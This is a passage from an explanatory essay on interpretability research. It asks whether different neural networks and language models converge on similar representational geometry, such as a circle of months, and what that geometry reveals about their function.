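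The function does restrict topology in one simple case. Suppose the inputs form a continuous ring, the hidden activity changes continuously along it, and the network gives a different output for every point. Two points can't share hidden activity, because they would then have the same output. The hidden activity must therefore form a closed loop that never crosses itself, although the loop can be so stretched and folded that it doesn't look like a circle when plotted. This argument doesn't apply to the twelve months, because they are separate items with no continuous path between them.

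### Do different networks converge?

Different networks can have similar geometry, even though function leaves so much freedom. Theiss and colleagues cite several studies that found similar representations in networks with different tasks, types of data and architectures. One is by Huh and colleagues, who named this idea the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. Examples in language models include the circle of months, which appears in models from different companies, and the map of the sky, which six of seven models contained.

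There is also evidence against convergence. Theiss and colleagues cite studies in which networks with the same architecture differed in their geometry. Networks that combine permutations can learn different irreducible representations from different random starts, and the map of the sky was weak in GPT-OSS-120B. Two networks might share a topology, such as a loop of months, but differ in the distances along it.

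The contravariance principle is one proposed explanation for convergence, since language models and large image models have very demanding tasks. Theiss and colleagues object that harder tasks usually come with larger networks, which can implement each function with more geometries. A harder task can therefore narrow down what networks compute without narrowing down how they represent it. For example, if a harder task reduces the number of possible functions from 100 to 10, but the larger network can implement each function with 50 geometries instead of 5, there are 500 possible combinations of function and geometry in both cases.

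This objection only partly undermines Cao and Yamins's argument, because they claimed only that systems would be similar in ways that matter for their function, and they noted that their approach works best when a network is just large enough for its task. But the objection does show that task difficulty can't explain why very large networks have similar geometries. Something else, such as weight decay or another shared feature of training, must determine which of the possible geometries they learn.

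Shared data are another possible explanation. Similar training texts contain similar associations between months and seasons, and these are enough to produce the circle in word embeddings. To separate the explanations, a researcher could train each of two architectures on ordinary text and on text that links the seasons to the wrong months. If the order of the months changed in the same way in both architectures, the data would explain that part of the convergence, but if the order stayed the same, there would have to be another cause.

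### Does the geometry reveal the function?

We can learn little about what a network does from a shape that follows from the data alone. Representations of the months form a circle in word embeddings and in GPT-2, neither of which can do calendar arithmetic. Training strengthened the weights that produce the circle because they improved word prediction. The circle could therefore have a role in predicting words, but this doesn't mean its function is to add months.

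Theiss and colleagues also show that two networks with completely different functions can have almost identical geometry. Adding one network's hidden units to the other produces an example if the added units have large activity and readout weights that make their effects cancel out. Someone who compared only the Gram matrices would conclude that the two networks work alike.

Two systems can do the same job and share a shape without the shape helping both of them do it. The navigation networks, for example, track position with band cells and don't need their grid cells to do so. A researcher who knew from biology that grid cells support path integration would have assigned them the wrong role in these networks.

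### What is missing for large models

In large language models, even the functions of well-studied parts remain uncertain. Feucht and colleagues tested the hidden units that add numbers in Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic and calendar questions, so we don't know what else those units do on ordinary text. It is also unclear how narrowly to describe their function, since they track the last digit of a sum, add numbers and help to predict the next token. Elber-Dorozko describes a similar "grain problem" in biology, where one can describe the same selection pressure in finer or coarser terms and nothing determines which description is right.

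Another obstacle is that developers often publish a model's weights without the full text it was trained on, so researchers have to substitute other texts. Wikipedia was a good enough substitute for explaining how Gemma represents the months, probably because many kinds of text associate months with seasons in similar ways, but not for explaining the map of the sky. Without the actual training text, a failed prediction could mean that the theory is wrong or that the substitute text is unlike the original.

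Most chatbots also go through several stages of training. They first learn to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers, and often to earn rewards for answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. Each stage has its own objective, and each later stage starts from the previous stage's weights. By contrast, the derivations of waves in modular addition assume a single objective and small random starting weights.

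A shape from the first stage could persist even if the later objectives don't require it. It could also acquire a new use. For example, the circle of months might form during word prediction, and a later stage might train the model to use it for calendar questions. A researcher with only the final weights couldn't tell whether this happened or the circle first formed during the later stage. With copies of the model saved after each stage, the researcher could check when the circle appears and when altering it begins to affect the model's answers.
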